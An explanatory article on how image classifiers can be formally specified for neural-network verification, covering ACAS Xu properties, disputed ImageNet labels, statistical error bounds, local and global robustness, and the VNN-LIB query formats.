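# Formal specification of image classification for neural-network verification

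## What a specification is and how it differs from a training loss

Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property. It grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. He could prove this because "factorial" is defined independently of the routine. Such a definition can serve as a specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must do, exact enough for a program to check.

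People want a network that labels photographs to give every real image the right label. Nobody has a definition of "real image" or "dog" to use in a specification, as Turing used the factorial, and Albarghouthi calls proving this property unrealistic. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, and since 2020 the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared programs that prove them.

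### The classifier and its training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier for these images is a function f that takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores, one per digit. The label is the digit with the highest score.

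Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant together, and applies a non-linear function to the result. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers collect m images x₁, …, xₘ with their correct labels y₁, …, yₘ, pick a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong the network is on a single image, and let an algorithm adjust the weights w to bring the average down. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the quantity as

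L(w) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w),

where the sum runs over the m training images, R(w) is a penalty that favours simpler networks, and the positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training is the search for weights that make L(w) small. Afterwards the developers usually measure accuracy, the share of correct labels, on a separate set of test images.

### The verification problem

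A verification problem contains no average. In the form Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give it, the task is to decide whether

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The precondition P selects the inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition Q is the condition the output must meet for those inputs. Seshia and colleagues use a slightly more general version in which Q can depend on the input as well as the output. "Every image gets its right label" needs that version because the right label depends on the image.

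A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, and a single one refutes the property. Albarghouthi gives a toy example with the function f(x) = x + 1, the precondition x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition f(x) ≤ 1. The property is false because f(0.1) = 1.1. Tightening the precondition to x ≤ 0 makes the property true for all of the infinitely many inputs it allows. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, but adding 1 to both sides of x ≤ 0 does.

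In the standard formulation described by Seshia and colleagues, a verification procedure takes a system, a model of its environment, and a property that the two together must satisfy. It returns either a proof or a counterexample. When the system is a single network, the environment model reduces to the precondition, which describes the possible inputs. For an image classifier, these are the pictures a camera might deliver.

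A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input the specification covers. It usually searches for a counterexample and reports the specification proved once it has ruled out every possibility. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict.

A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, if a verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value each term can have, it computes that f(x) = x − x lies between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. That is correct, but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the output is always 0. Complete methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but this can be slow. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice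 the worst cases can take exponentially long.

Soundness is also harder to achieve in a working program than on paper. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that their method for ReLU networks is both sound and complete. But their program rounded its numbers to run faster, and they acknowledged that this meant they could no longer guarantee soundness. In their report on the latest competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools on the main set of benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

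The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues list having tools provide a proof with that verdict as a long-term goal.

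### What a low average leaves open

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two tiny networks with the same architecture of two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, since its formula reduces to max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. The second has irregular weights of the kind training tends to produce. It returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Its average error on pairs like these is small, so someone who tested it on them might well conclude that it had learned to take the maximum.

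With the same weights, the input (−5, −5) makes all three ReLU units output zero, so the network returns only its constant term, 0.07. The right answer is −5. "Maximum" has a definition, so the specification is easy to write here: for all x₁ and x₂, the output equals the larger one. Even with an allowed error of 0.5, which is enough for all three of Bollig's samples to pass, (−5, −5) is a counterexample. A sound verifier could not declare the property proved, even if nobody had tested negative numbers.

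The same thing can happen with images, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pictures of road signs, 100 of which show a stop sign half covered in snow. A classifier that mislabels only those 100 pictures has 99% accuracy, the same as a classifier that makes 100 unrelated mistakes scattered across the set.

The worse classifier can even have the lower training loss. A common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the 9,900 ordinary pictures and 0.007 on the 100 snowy ones. Its average loss is about 0.060. Network B gives the correct label a probability of 0.94 on all 10,000 pictures. Its average loss is about 0.062, slightly higher than A's, even though it classifies every picture correctly.

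This also assumes that the test set contains snowy signs. If only one picture in 100,000 shows a snowy sign, a random test set of 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a classifier that always fails on them can then score 100%.

Testing is still useful. If the test images are drawn at random from the same source as the images the classifier will later process, accuracy is a fair estimate of how often the classifier will be right. Seshia and colleagues point out that many theoretical guarantees in machine learning rest on this assumption. But accuracy is only a proportion, so it doesn't show which images the classifier will get wrong, and the estimate no longer applies when the source changes, for example when snow covers the road signs.

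A test set becomes a true specification if the precondition is "x is one of these 10,000 images" and the postcondition is "the label is the recorded one". Running the network on each image then proves or refutes it. But the specification covers only those 10,000 isolated points, and leaves out even images that differ from them by one shade of grey in one pixel. The loss formula has the same limitation, because it includes only the images x₁ to xₘ and has no condition P to cover images nobody has collected. Cordeiro and colleagues make this argument about robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should change the output little. They say networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data.

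### A network whose specification can be written

Engineers could write down P and Q for the networks in the field's oldest benchmark, which come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was difficult to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

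Each network takes five measured quantities as input and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that the networks, which are continuous functions, have no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

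They therefore checked ten properties with their verifier. In words, property 3 is that an intruder straight ahead and approaching must never yield "clear of conflict". As a formula it has this precondition:

| Input | Condition | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | roughly half a kilometre |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within about 3.4° of straight ahead |
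| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians | within about 2.4° of head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 300 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 290 metres per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the 45 networks in just under eight hours of computing. They left out the three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation.

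The formula covers fewer cases than the sentence. It excludes an intruder 1,400 feet away. It also excludes one whose heading is off by a degree to the other side, because the system measures angles from −π to π and the condition includes only the positive end of that range. At these speeds, the two aircraft close the remaining distance in less than a second, so a correct advisory at that point would hardly help. The property is a sanity check on the network, and proving it falls far short of proving that aircraft will not collide. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) supports this. It examined the networks in closed loop, where each advisory affects the next set of measurements, and found unsafe encounters, including one with a slow intruder.

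Writing the properties required knowledge of aviation, and the engineers still did not get them all right. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable. It came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. For property 8, the counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A verifier cannot distinguish these two cases. Albarghouthi, who thinks specification is harder than verification, notes that even a domain expert might miss some corner cases.

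The computation, at least, has become much easier. In 2017 the verifier timed out on property 7 and on four of the networks for property 1. In the 2026 competition three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found that it was violated in 47.

ACAS Xu could be specified because its inputs have meanings. The first input, for example, is a distance in feet. An engineer can say what an aircraft should do at 1,500 feet, so a range of values describes a range of situations, and five short conditions are enough to pick out a head-on encounter. A single pixel value doesn't describe a situation in this way. The condition "pixel 391 is brighter than 0.5" is true of some sevens, some ones and a lot of random noise, so it doesn't determine a label. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left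 may change pixel 391 from white to black, but the digit is still a 7. To cover all the sevens, a precondition would have to constrain all 784 pixel values jointly.

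## Why the full labelling task resists formal definition

A formula over 784 pixel values would be long, but verifiers can handle long formulas. The trouble is that nobody knows which formula to write. Let I be the set of natural images, the ones a camera or scanner could deliver in use. Let h(x) be the true label of image x, and let f(x) now stand for the label the network returns instead of its ten scores. The ideal specification is then

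for every class c and every x in I, h(x) = c ⇒ f(x) = c.

The logic is simple, but a verifier cannot use this line, because neither I nor h has a definition in terms of pixel values.

### Human perception as the standard

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat a classifier as an approximation of a function that models how humans perceive images. Their definitions represent this function only by a symbol, and finding its value for a new image requires asking a person. They conclude that image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense". Seshia and colleagues similarly write that it is "very hard, if not impossible" to produce a formal specification of the task for any network that mimics human perception.

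Some image categories may also have no complete definition for engineers to find. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that these categories also depend on examples.

A finite table could in principle define the MNIST labelling task by listing the right label for every possible image. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so the table would need 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, entries. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever fill in the table. A useful definition would have to compress it into something people can write and check.

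A verifier needs a condition on pixel values, and a phrase such as "tiles that contain a traffic light" doesn't provide one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives picking out these tiles as an example of a task where a precise description is relatively easy to write. That is true for a person who already knows what a traffic light looks like.

The set I is just as hard to define. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as the inputs the network will receive in operation, and note that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. If a specification replaces I with a set that is too wide, the verifier will report counterexamples that are pure noise, for which no label is right or wrong. If the set is too narrow, the proof will not cover some images that the camera will deliver.

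The network's version of a class has an exact formula. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it as the set of all x with p(c | x) > p₀, where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c and p₀ is a chosen threshold. The human version, the set of natural images that people would confidently put in class c, has only this verbal description.

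### The circularity argument

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution" to the learning problem. Engineers train a network because they cannot write the labelling function h as a formula. With such a formula, they could run h directly and would not need the network.

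The last step doesn't follow, because a full specification can still be useful. The designers of ACAS Xu had the complete function in their lookup table, but they still trained networks to save space. Similarly, an h that took an hour per image would be worth replacing with a fast network, and it would be an excellent specification for that network. The argument shows only that anyone who writes a full specification in a form that a computer can run has already solved the labelling problem.

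Checking an image's label is not much easier than finding it. A program that could decide, for any image and any digit, whether that digit is the right label could also label the image by trying all ten digits, which takes at most ten checks. Factoring a large number is different, because finding the factors is hard but anyone can check them by multiplying.

The reply works better for definitions that are hard to invert. For example, a generator (a simulator, formula or trained network that turns a few scene parameters into an image) can define the sevens as all the images it produces when the digit is set to 7, even if recovering the digit from an image takes a long search.

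Geng and colleagues instead define the set of inputs by how units in the trained network respond. They run the training images of one digit through the network and note which ReLU units give a positive output. The units that stay in the same state, positive or zero, on all or nearly all of these images form an activation pattern. A verifier can then try to prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as that digit.

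Including more units in a digit's pattern rules out more images of other digits, but also more images of that digit. When the patterns included only units that behaved identically on every training image of a digit, 9,749 of the 10,000 MNIST test images fitted the pattern of their own digit, but there were also 208 cases of an image fitting the pattern of another digit. Accepting units that agreed on at least 99% of the training images added units to the patterns and reduced the two numbers to 7,815 and 24. The verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

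These patterns come from the network under test, so a proof about them cannot show that the network has learned the wrong thing. One test image labelled 7 fits the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues present it as an example of imperfect data, and a person looking at it may agree, but the proof cannot show whether the network or the label is wrong.

### Partial specifications

Engineers can also write a partial specification instead of a full definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a partial specification as a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. It may allow several outputs for each legal input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one.

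Salay and Czarnecki took up the problem because ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify every component completely. They reviewed the verification and testing methods the standard recommends and weighted each by the strength of the recommendation. They found that about half no longer apply without a specification, even if people can read and understand how the component works. They propose that developers instead write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the training and test data.

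One example is a classifier that decides whether an image shows a pedestrian. Being less than 8 feet tall is a necessary condition, so labelling anything taller a pedestrian is almost certainly a mistake. A sufficient condition is that the object is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet that condition but is still a pedestrian.

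Both conditions are easy to write in logic, with predicates such as Leg(l) and Torso(t). But "leg" and "torso" have no definition in terms of pixels either, so the formula replaces one undefined concept with several others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a jointed wire-frame model, which a program can match against an image, though the model must still learn some details from examples.

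*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network, CLIP, to give words such as "wheels" a measurable meaning. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures and turns both images and sentences into lists of numbers. An image's score for "wheels" is the similarity between its list and the average list for several captions about wheels. A specification can then require "wheels" to score higher than "ears" whenever the classifier labels an image "truck". This requirement is exact enough for a program to check, but its meaning depends on whether CLIP recognises wheels, and CLIP is another trained network with no specification of its own.

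Some partial specifications avoid such words. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant as a change g to the image that must leave the answer the same, so that F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x. Their example moves the image one pixel to the right.

Even the rule that shifting an image by one pixel must not change its label needs a precondition. Suppose each shift moves the image one pixel to the right and fills the empty left column with black. After 28 shifts, every 28 × 28 image is completely black. If no single shift may change the label, every image must get the same label as the black one, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label meets the specification. The rule must therefore stop applying before the object leaves the frame, which requires a definition of where the object is.

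A classifier that always outputs "no pedestrian" would satisfy both the shift rule and the height rule. It would violate only the sufficient condition about legs and a torso. Partial specifications can therefore reveal particular mistakes, but a network can satisfy a set of them and still be useless at its task.

### Disputed labels

The ideal specification also assumes that each image has one true label. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose 50,000 validation images are the usual test set. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether that class was present. These people did not compare the class with the other 999.

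Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation images. They used a group of image models to propose candidate labels and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people judged each candidate label for the remaining 24,889 images, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model then combined the answers, accounting for each person's reliability. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with no label.

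Some of the disagreement comes from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", which nobody can tell apart in a picture. Some also comes from images that show several objects. Most pictures of a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the biases of the labelling procedure as well as the contents of the pictures.

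Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for plain mistakes in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each one. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five saw the recorded class in the image. On average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. For ImageNet the figure was 5.8%, or 2,916 images, and the workers often failed to agree on a replacement:

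| Workers' verdict on the 2,916 ImageNet errors | Images |
|---|---|
| Majority for the label the algorithm suggested | 1,428 |
| Majority for both labels | 597 |
| Majority for neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

The largest effort so far found a higher error rate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to go through all 50,000 images. The study found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label. Only 28,685 images, or 57%, had exactly one valid label that matched the original.

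Those numbers depend on rules that the team had to change along the way. The team first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how far each person zoomed in, so it limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. The team also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. Four earlier studies had put the share of images with several valid labels between 11.0% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure of 33.3% to having labelled exhaustively at first. On a set of difficult images where the answer from the AI model GPT-4o differed from theirs, the annotators accepted its answer in about half the cases.

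A specification can allow for several valid labels by replacing h(x) with a set L(x) of acceptable labels and requiring f(x) to be in L(x), which is how Beyer and colleagues score models. This handles synonyms and scenes with several objects, but someone still has to supply L(x) for every image, and the ImageNet studies show how much the chosen labels depend on the instructions given to annotators.

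Labels are far less contentious for handwritten digits. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 15 errors among the 10,000 MNIST test images. Yet h has no clear boundary even there. If a clear 1 is blended into a clear 7 in 100 small steps, and every image must be labelled either 1 or 7, the label has to flip at some step, and two people would be unlikely to choose the same one. The precondition could exclude the doubtful images in the middle, but it would then have to specify exactly which images are doubtful.

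### How much of pixel space the training images cover

Cordeiro and colleagues report that the most common substitute for I is a collection of small regions around the training images. MNIST has 60,000 of these. Around each one, take the box of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. A box is at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 directions, so the boxes together fill at most

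60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴

of the pixel space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴³. The true share is smaller, because boxes can overlap and a black pixel cannot get any darker. Still, every box contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁹ different images, since even a fully black pixel has 26 permitted shades.

Volume, and so the share of 10⁻⁵⁴³, is a poor measure of how well a specification covers the digits, because nearly all of pixel space consists of images that look like television static. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, and in an ordinary one at least half the pixels have a value below 0.1. Images with this feature make up less than 10⁻¹⁷³ of the space, and in most of them the other pixels are noise too. A perfect definition of the digits would therefore also cover a tiny share, while a specification that covered 99% of the space could miss every digit. Volume is also very sensitive to the choice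 of radius. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the upper limit on the share by 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues report that boxes around the training images, which let each pixel vary by up to a fixed radius, can verify 0% of test images. In one of their examples, changing the pixels of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 each makes the network label it as 8. Any box around the 1 that includes this altered copy fails verification, but a new handwritten 1 can differ from the training image by much more than 0.2 in some pixels. If its stroke leans slightly differently, some pixels along the edge change from black to nearly white, a difference close to 1. Experiments with human observers can help set the radius, but a box wide enough to let some pixels go from black to white lets every pixel do so.

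### An error rate as the specification

A statistical specification gives up the word "every". Huang and colleagues describe the traditional measure of a classifier's correctness as its risk, the probability that it mislabels an image drawn from an input distribution μ. The distribution states how likely each image is to turn up. The specification then reads

Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ p, for x drawn from μ.

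Testing this requires no formula for I or h, because sample images take the place of I and the people who label them that of h.

A classifier with true error rate p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of getting all N test images right. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which for large N is about −ln(0.05)/N, or 3/N. At any higher error rate, the test would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score. A perfect score on 10,000 images puts this limit at 0.03%. To lower it to one error in a million, the classifier would have to get three million images right. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

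The calculation requires independent samples from μ. Ten thousand consecutive frames from a camera that takes 30 a second cover less than six minutes of driving, and many of them show the same few signs. The developers must also have finished the network before they look at the test images. If they try many networks on the same images and keep the one with the best score, the limit no longer holds.

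The labels must also be accurate enough. On MNIST, a classifier that made no mistakes would appear to fail on the 15 wrongly labelled test images, giving a measured error rate of 0.15%. That is five times the upper limit on the error rate that a perfect score would support. On ImageNet, label errors make it impossible to measure small error rates without first relabelling the images.

Even when all these conditions are met, the limit applies only to μ. If one picture in 100,000 shows a snowy road sign, the classifier that fails only on such signs has an error rate of 0.001%. A test on 10,000 pictures will probably find no failure, and the resulting limit of 0.03% is correct. In a hard winter, when one picture in 20 shows a snowy sign, the same classifier has an error rate of 5%, more than 160 times the limit.

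The guarantee can still bound the error rate after a shift if the size of the shift is known. If no image becomes more than r times as likely as before, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most r. In the snow example, r is 5,000, so the bound is 5,000 times 0.03%, or 150%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For images that never occurred under μ, no finite r is large enough.

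Much subtler shifts than snow can affect a classifier's accuracy. Beyer and colleagues recount that when researchers tried to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs, the accuracy of existing classifiers dropped by 12% on the new images. Later work traced the drop to a statistical bias that the researchers had accidentally introduced while copying the procedure. Salay and Czarnecki point out that inputs can also drift once a system is in use, so a limit established before a car goes on sale needs fresh samples to remain valid.

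## Local robustness as the property checked instead

Most researchers who verify image classifiers take one known image and a set of slightly altered copies of it, and try to prove that the network labels all of them correctly. This property is called local robustness. Unlike an error rate, it allows no exceptions, but it covers only these images rather than all natural images.

Cordeiro and colleagues trace interest in local robustness to a paper by Szegedy and co-authors, who found that changes too small for people to notice can alter the label that even a very accurate network gives an image. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fit adversarial attacks into the standard verification problem. The network is the system, the attacker is its environment, and robustness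 is the property that the two together must satisfy.

### Building the property

Take a test image a with the recorded label c. An altered copy x is allowed if no pixel differs from the same pixel in a by more than a pixel budget ε. The largest difference over all pixels is known as the maximum norm, or L∞ norm:

‖x − a‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − aᵢ|.

Let sⱼ(x) be the score the network gives to class j. The network is locally robust at a if

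for all x in [0, 1]ⁿ, ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ s_c(x) > sⱼ(x) for every class j ≠ c,

where n is the number of pixel values, 784 for MNIST. The images that meet the precondition form the perturbation set, which is a box with one side per pixel. If ε is 0.1, a grey pixel of 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. A black pixel may only go from 0 to 0.1, because no pixel value is below 0. All 784 pixels may change at once, each in its own direction. The precondition is therefore a list of intervals, just like the head-on encounter in ACAS Xu.

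Some definitions leave out the recorded label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the network give every altered copy the same label as the original image a. Cordeiro and colleagues require the network's output to change by no more than a small amount δ. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, always scoring "3" highest, satisfies both definitions at every image, but fails the definition that uses the recorded label at every image of another digit.

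### From one line to thousands

Verifiers look for counterexamples, so the query given to a verifier is the negation of the property. For an image of a 7, the query is whether some x has every pixel in its interval and sⱼ(x) ≥ s₇(x) for at least one other digit j. The original property required all nine conditions on the scores to hold, so the negation joins their nine negations with "or". If the verifier shows that no x satisfies the query, it has proved the property.

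It is easy to write "and" instead of "or" in the negation by mistake. The query then covers images on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 7, and ruling those out proves only that 7 always scores higher than at least one other digit.

Verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the query from a VNN-LIB file. In VNN-LIB 1.0, each variable stands for a single number, and there is no way to define something once and reuse it. An MNIST query has 784 input variables, 10 output variables and 1,568 bounds on the pixels. At one line each, these take up 2,362 lines before the condition on the scores is added. Cordeiro and colleagues likewise put the length of such a file at "a couple of thousand lines". One network in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 input values, which would need more than 450,000 lines in the same layout.

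The file contains the end points of the intervals but not ε, and it covers only one image, so a test set of 10,000 images needs 10,000 queries. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, automate writing these queries. The user writes the property once, with ε as a named quantity, and links it to a collection of labelled images.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out to repair more serious faults than length. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers of verifiers had implemented incompatible variants of it. In the new version, the query for an image of a 7 with a black top-left pixel looks like this:

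```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [28,28])
  (declare-output Y float32 [10]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.1))
   ... 1,566 more bounds ...
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[7]) (>= Y[1] Y[7]) ... (>= Y[9] Y[7])))
```

One line now declares all 784 pixels. But an assertion can compare only single numbers, so each pixel still needs its own bounds, and the file remains more than 1,500 lines long.

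The type "float32" specifies that the network computes with rounded 32-bit numbers. Many verifiers treat the numbers as exact reals instead. An author who accepts this can write "real", but the result may then not hold for the network as it runs.

A query can also involve several networks. Users can mark one network as equal to another, or as having the same structure with different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with its retrained version. Previously, they had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Queries can now also refer to hidden layers, so users can write the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues as a precondition.

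Finally, version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has a formal semantics, which defines each query mathematically as the question of whether any inputs make all the assertions true for the given networks. ONNX has no such definition, so Roy and colleagues list what a network format has to supply, including the function each network file computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a proof checker, to make sure it is consistent. But the meaning of an actual query still depends on what the ONNX file means. A working group has been preparing a definition for part of ONNX since 2024 and has not announced a release date.

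Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when they could not read something.

### The data as the specification

Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification", because it relies only on the labelled images to determine what is correct. They consider the resulting specification overfitted to those images, just as a network can overfit its training images.

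The specification therefore inherits wrong labels. If an image of a 1 is labelled 7, the property requires the network to output 7 for every image in the box around it, so a network that recognises the 1 fails. If a network has learned the mistake and passes, the verifier has proved that it mislabels every image in the box.

The other consequence is that the property covers only the surroundings of known images. Boxes around the MNIST training images covered none of the test images, as described above, and widening them soon brings in adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They included in the specification only altered copies that also fit the activation pattern of the class, and could then verify boxes up to ten times as wide. However, this specification leaves out altered copies outside the pattern, including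 the adversarial examples that made the wider boxes fail.

Local robustness still has advantages. It is exact, because the box and the condition on the scores are both defined by numbers, without undefined words such as "leg". Since 2026 the competition organisers have enforced this exactness by requiring a counterexample's input to lie inside the original box. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample from just outside the box.

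Using the same budgets also makes results comparable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the customary budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two.

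The best argument for local robustness is that correctness implies it when ε is small. Suppose the classifier might receive any image in the box around a, and people would label every such image c. The ideal specification then requires the label c throughout the box, which is local robustness at a. A counterexample to local robustness therefore shows that the classifier also violates the ideal specification, even though nobody can write that specification down.

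Both suppositions can fail. Ordinary camera noise can shift any one pixel by two steps, but it is very unlikely to produce an adversarial pattern across thousands of pixels, so such a pattern matters mainly where someone might create it on purpose. If ε is too large, people would no longer agree on the label for every image in the box. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them lies in both boxes and would need both labels. At ε = 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in every box, so no classifier can be locally robust at two images of different digits.

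### Why robustness cannot hold everywhere

Local robustness places no condition on images outside the boxes. An obvious extension is to drop the test images and require any two similar images to get the same label. With f(x) again standing for the label, global robustness is the property that

for all x and y in [0, 1]ⁿ, ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(y).

Only a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies this, however small ε is. To prove it, take any two images a and b, and let d be the largest difference between them in any pixel. Choose a whole number N that is at least d/ε, and define

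xₖ = a + (k/N)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, N.

These images form a straight line from x₀ = a to x_N = b. Each lies in pixel space because each of its pixel values is between the corresponding values in a and b. Neighbouring images differ by at most d/N, which is no more than ε, so by global robustness they have the same label. All the images on the line therefore have the same label, so f(a) = f(b). Since a and b were arbitrary, the classifier is constant.

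The walk is short because no two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel. Ten steps are enough for ε = 0.1, and 128 are enough for ε = 2/255. Restricting pixels to the 256 shades of an ordinary image file does not prevent the walk if ε is at least 1/255, because each step can still change every pixel by one shade.

The walk from a 1 to a 7 passes through blends that are neither. If the property covered only natural images, and natural images with different labels always differed by more than ε, the proof would break down and a useful classifier could be globally robust. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) relies on an assumption of this kind. Its method draws images from a probabilistic program whose output is supposed to stay well away from the true boundaries between classes. It then estimates how often the network is not robust on such images, and certifies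 the network if this risk is below a chosen threshold. The guarantee is statistical and applies only to the images the program produces.

### Exempting uncertain inputs

Athavale and colleagues keep the whole of pixel space but exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^sⱼ by the sum of these terms over all classes. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of the resulting probabilities. For a chosen threshold κ, the property becomes

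for all x and y, ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ f(x) = f(y).

The label may now change during the walk from a 1 to a 7, but only between two images that the network classifies with confidence no higher than κ.

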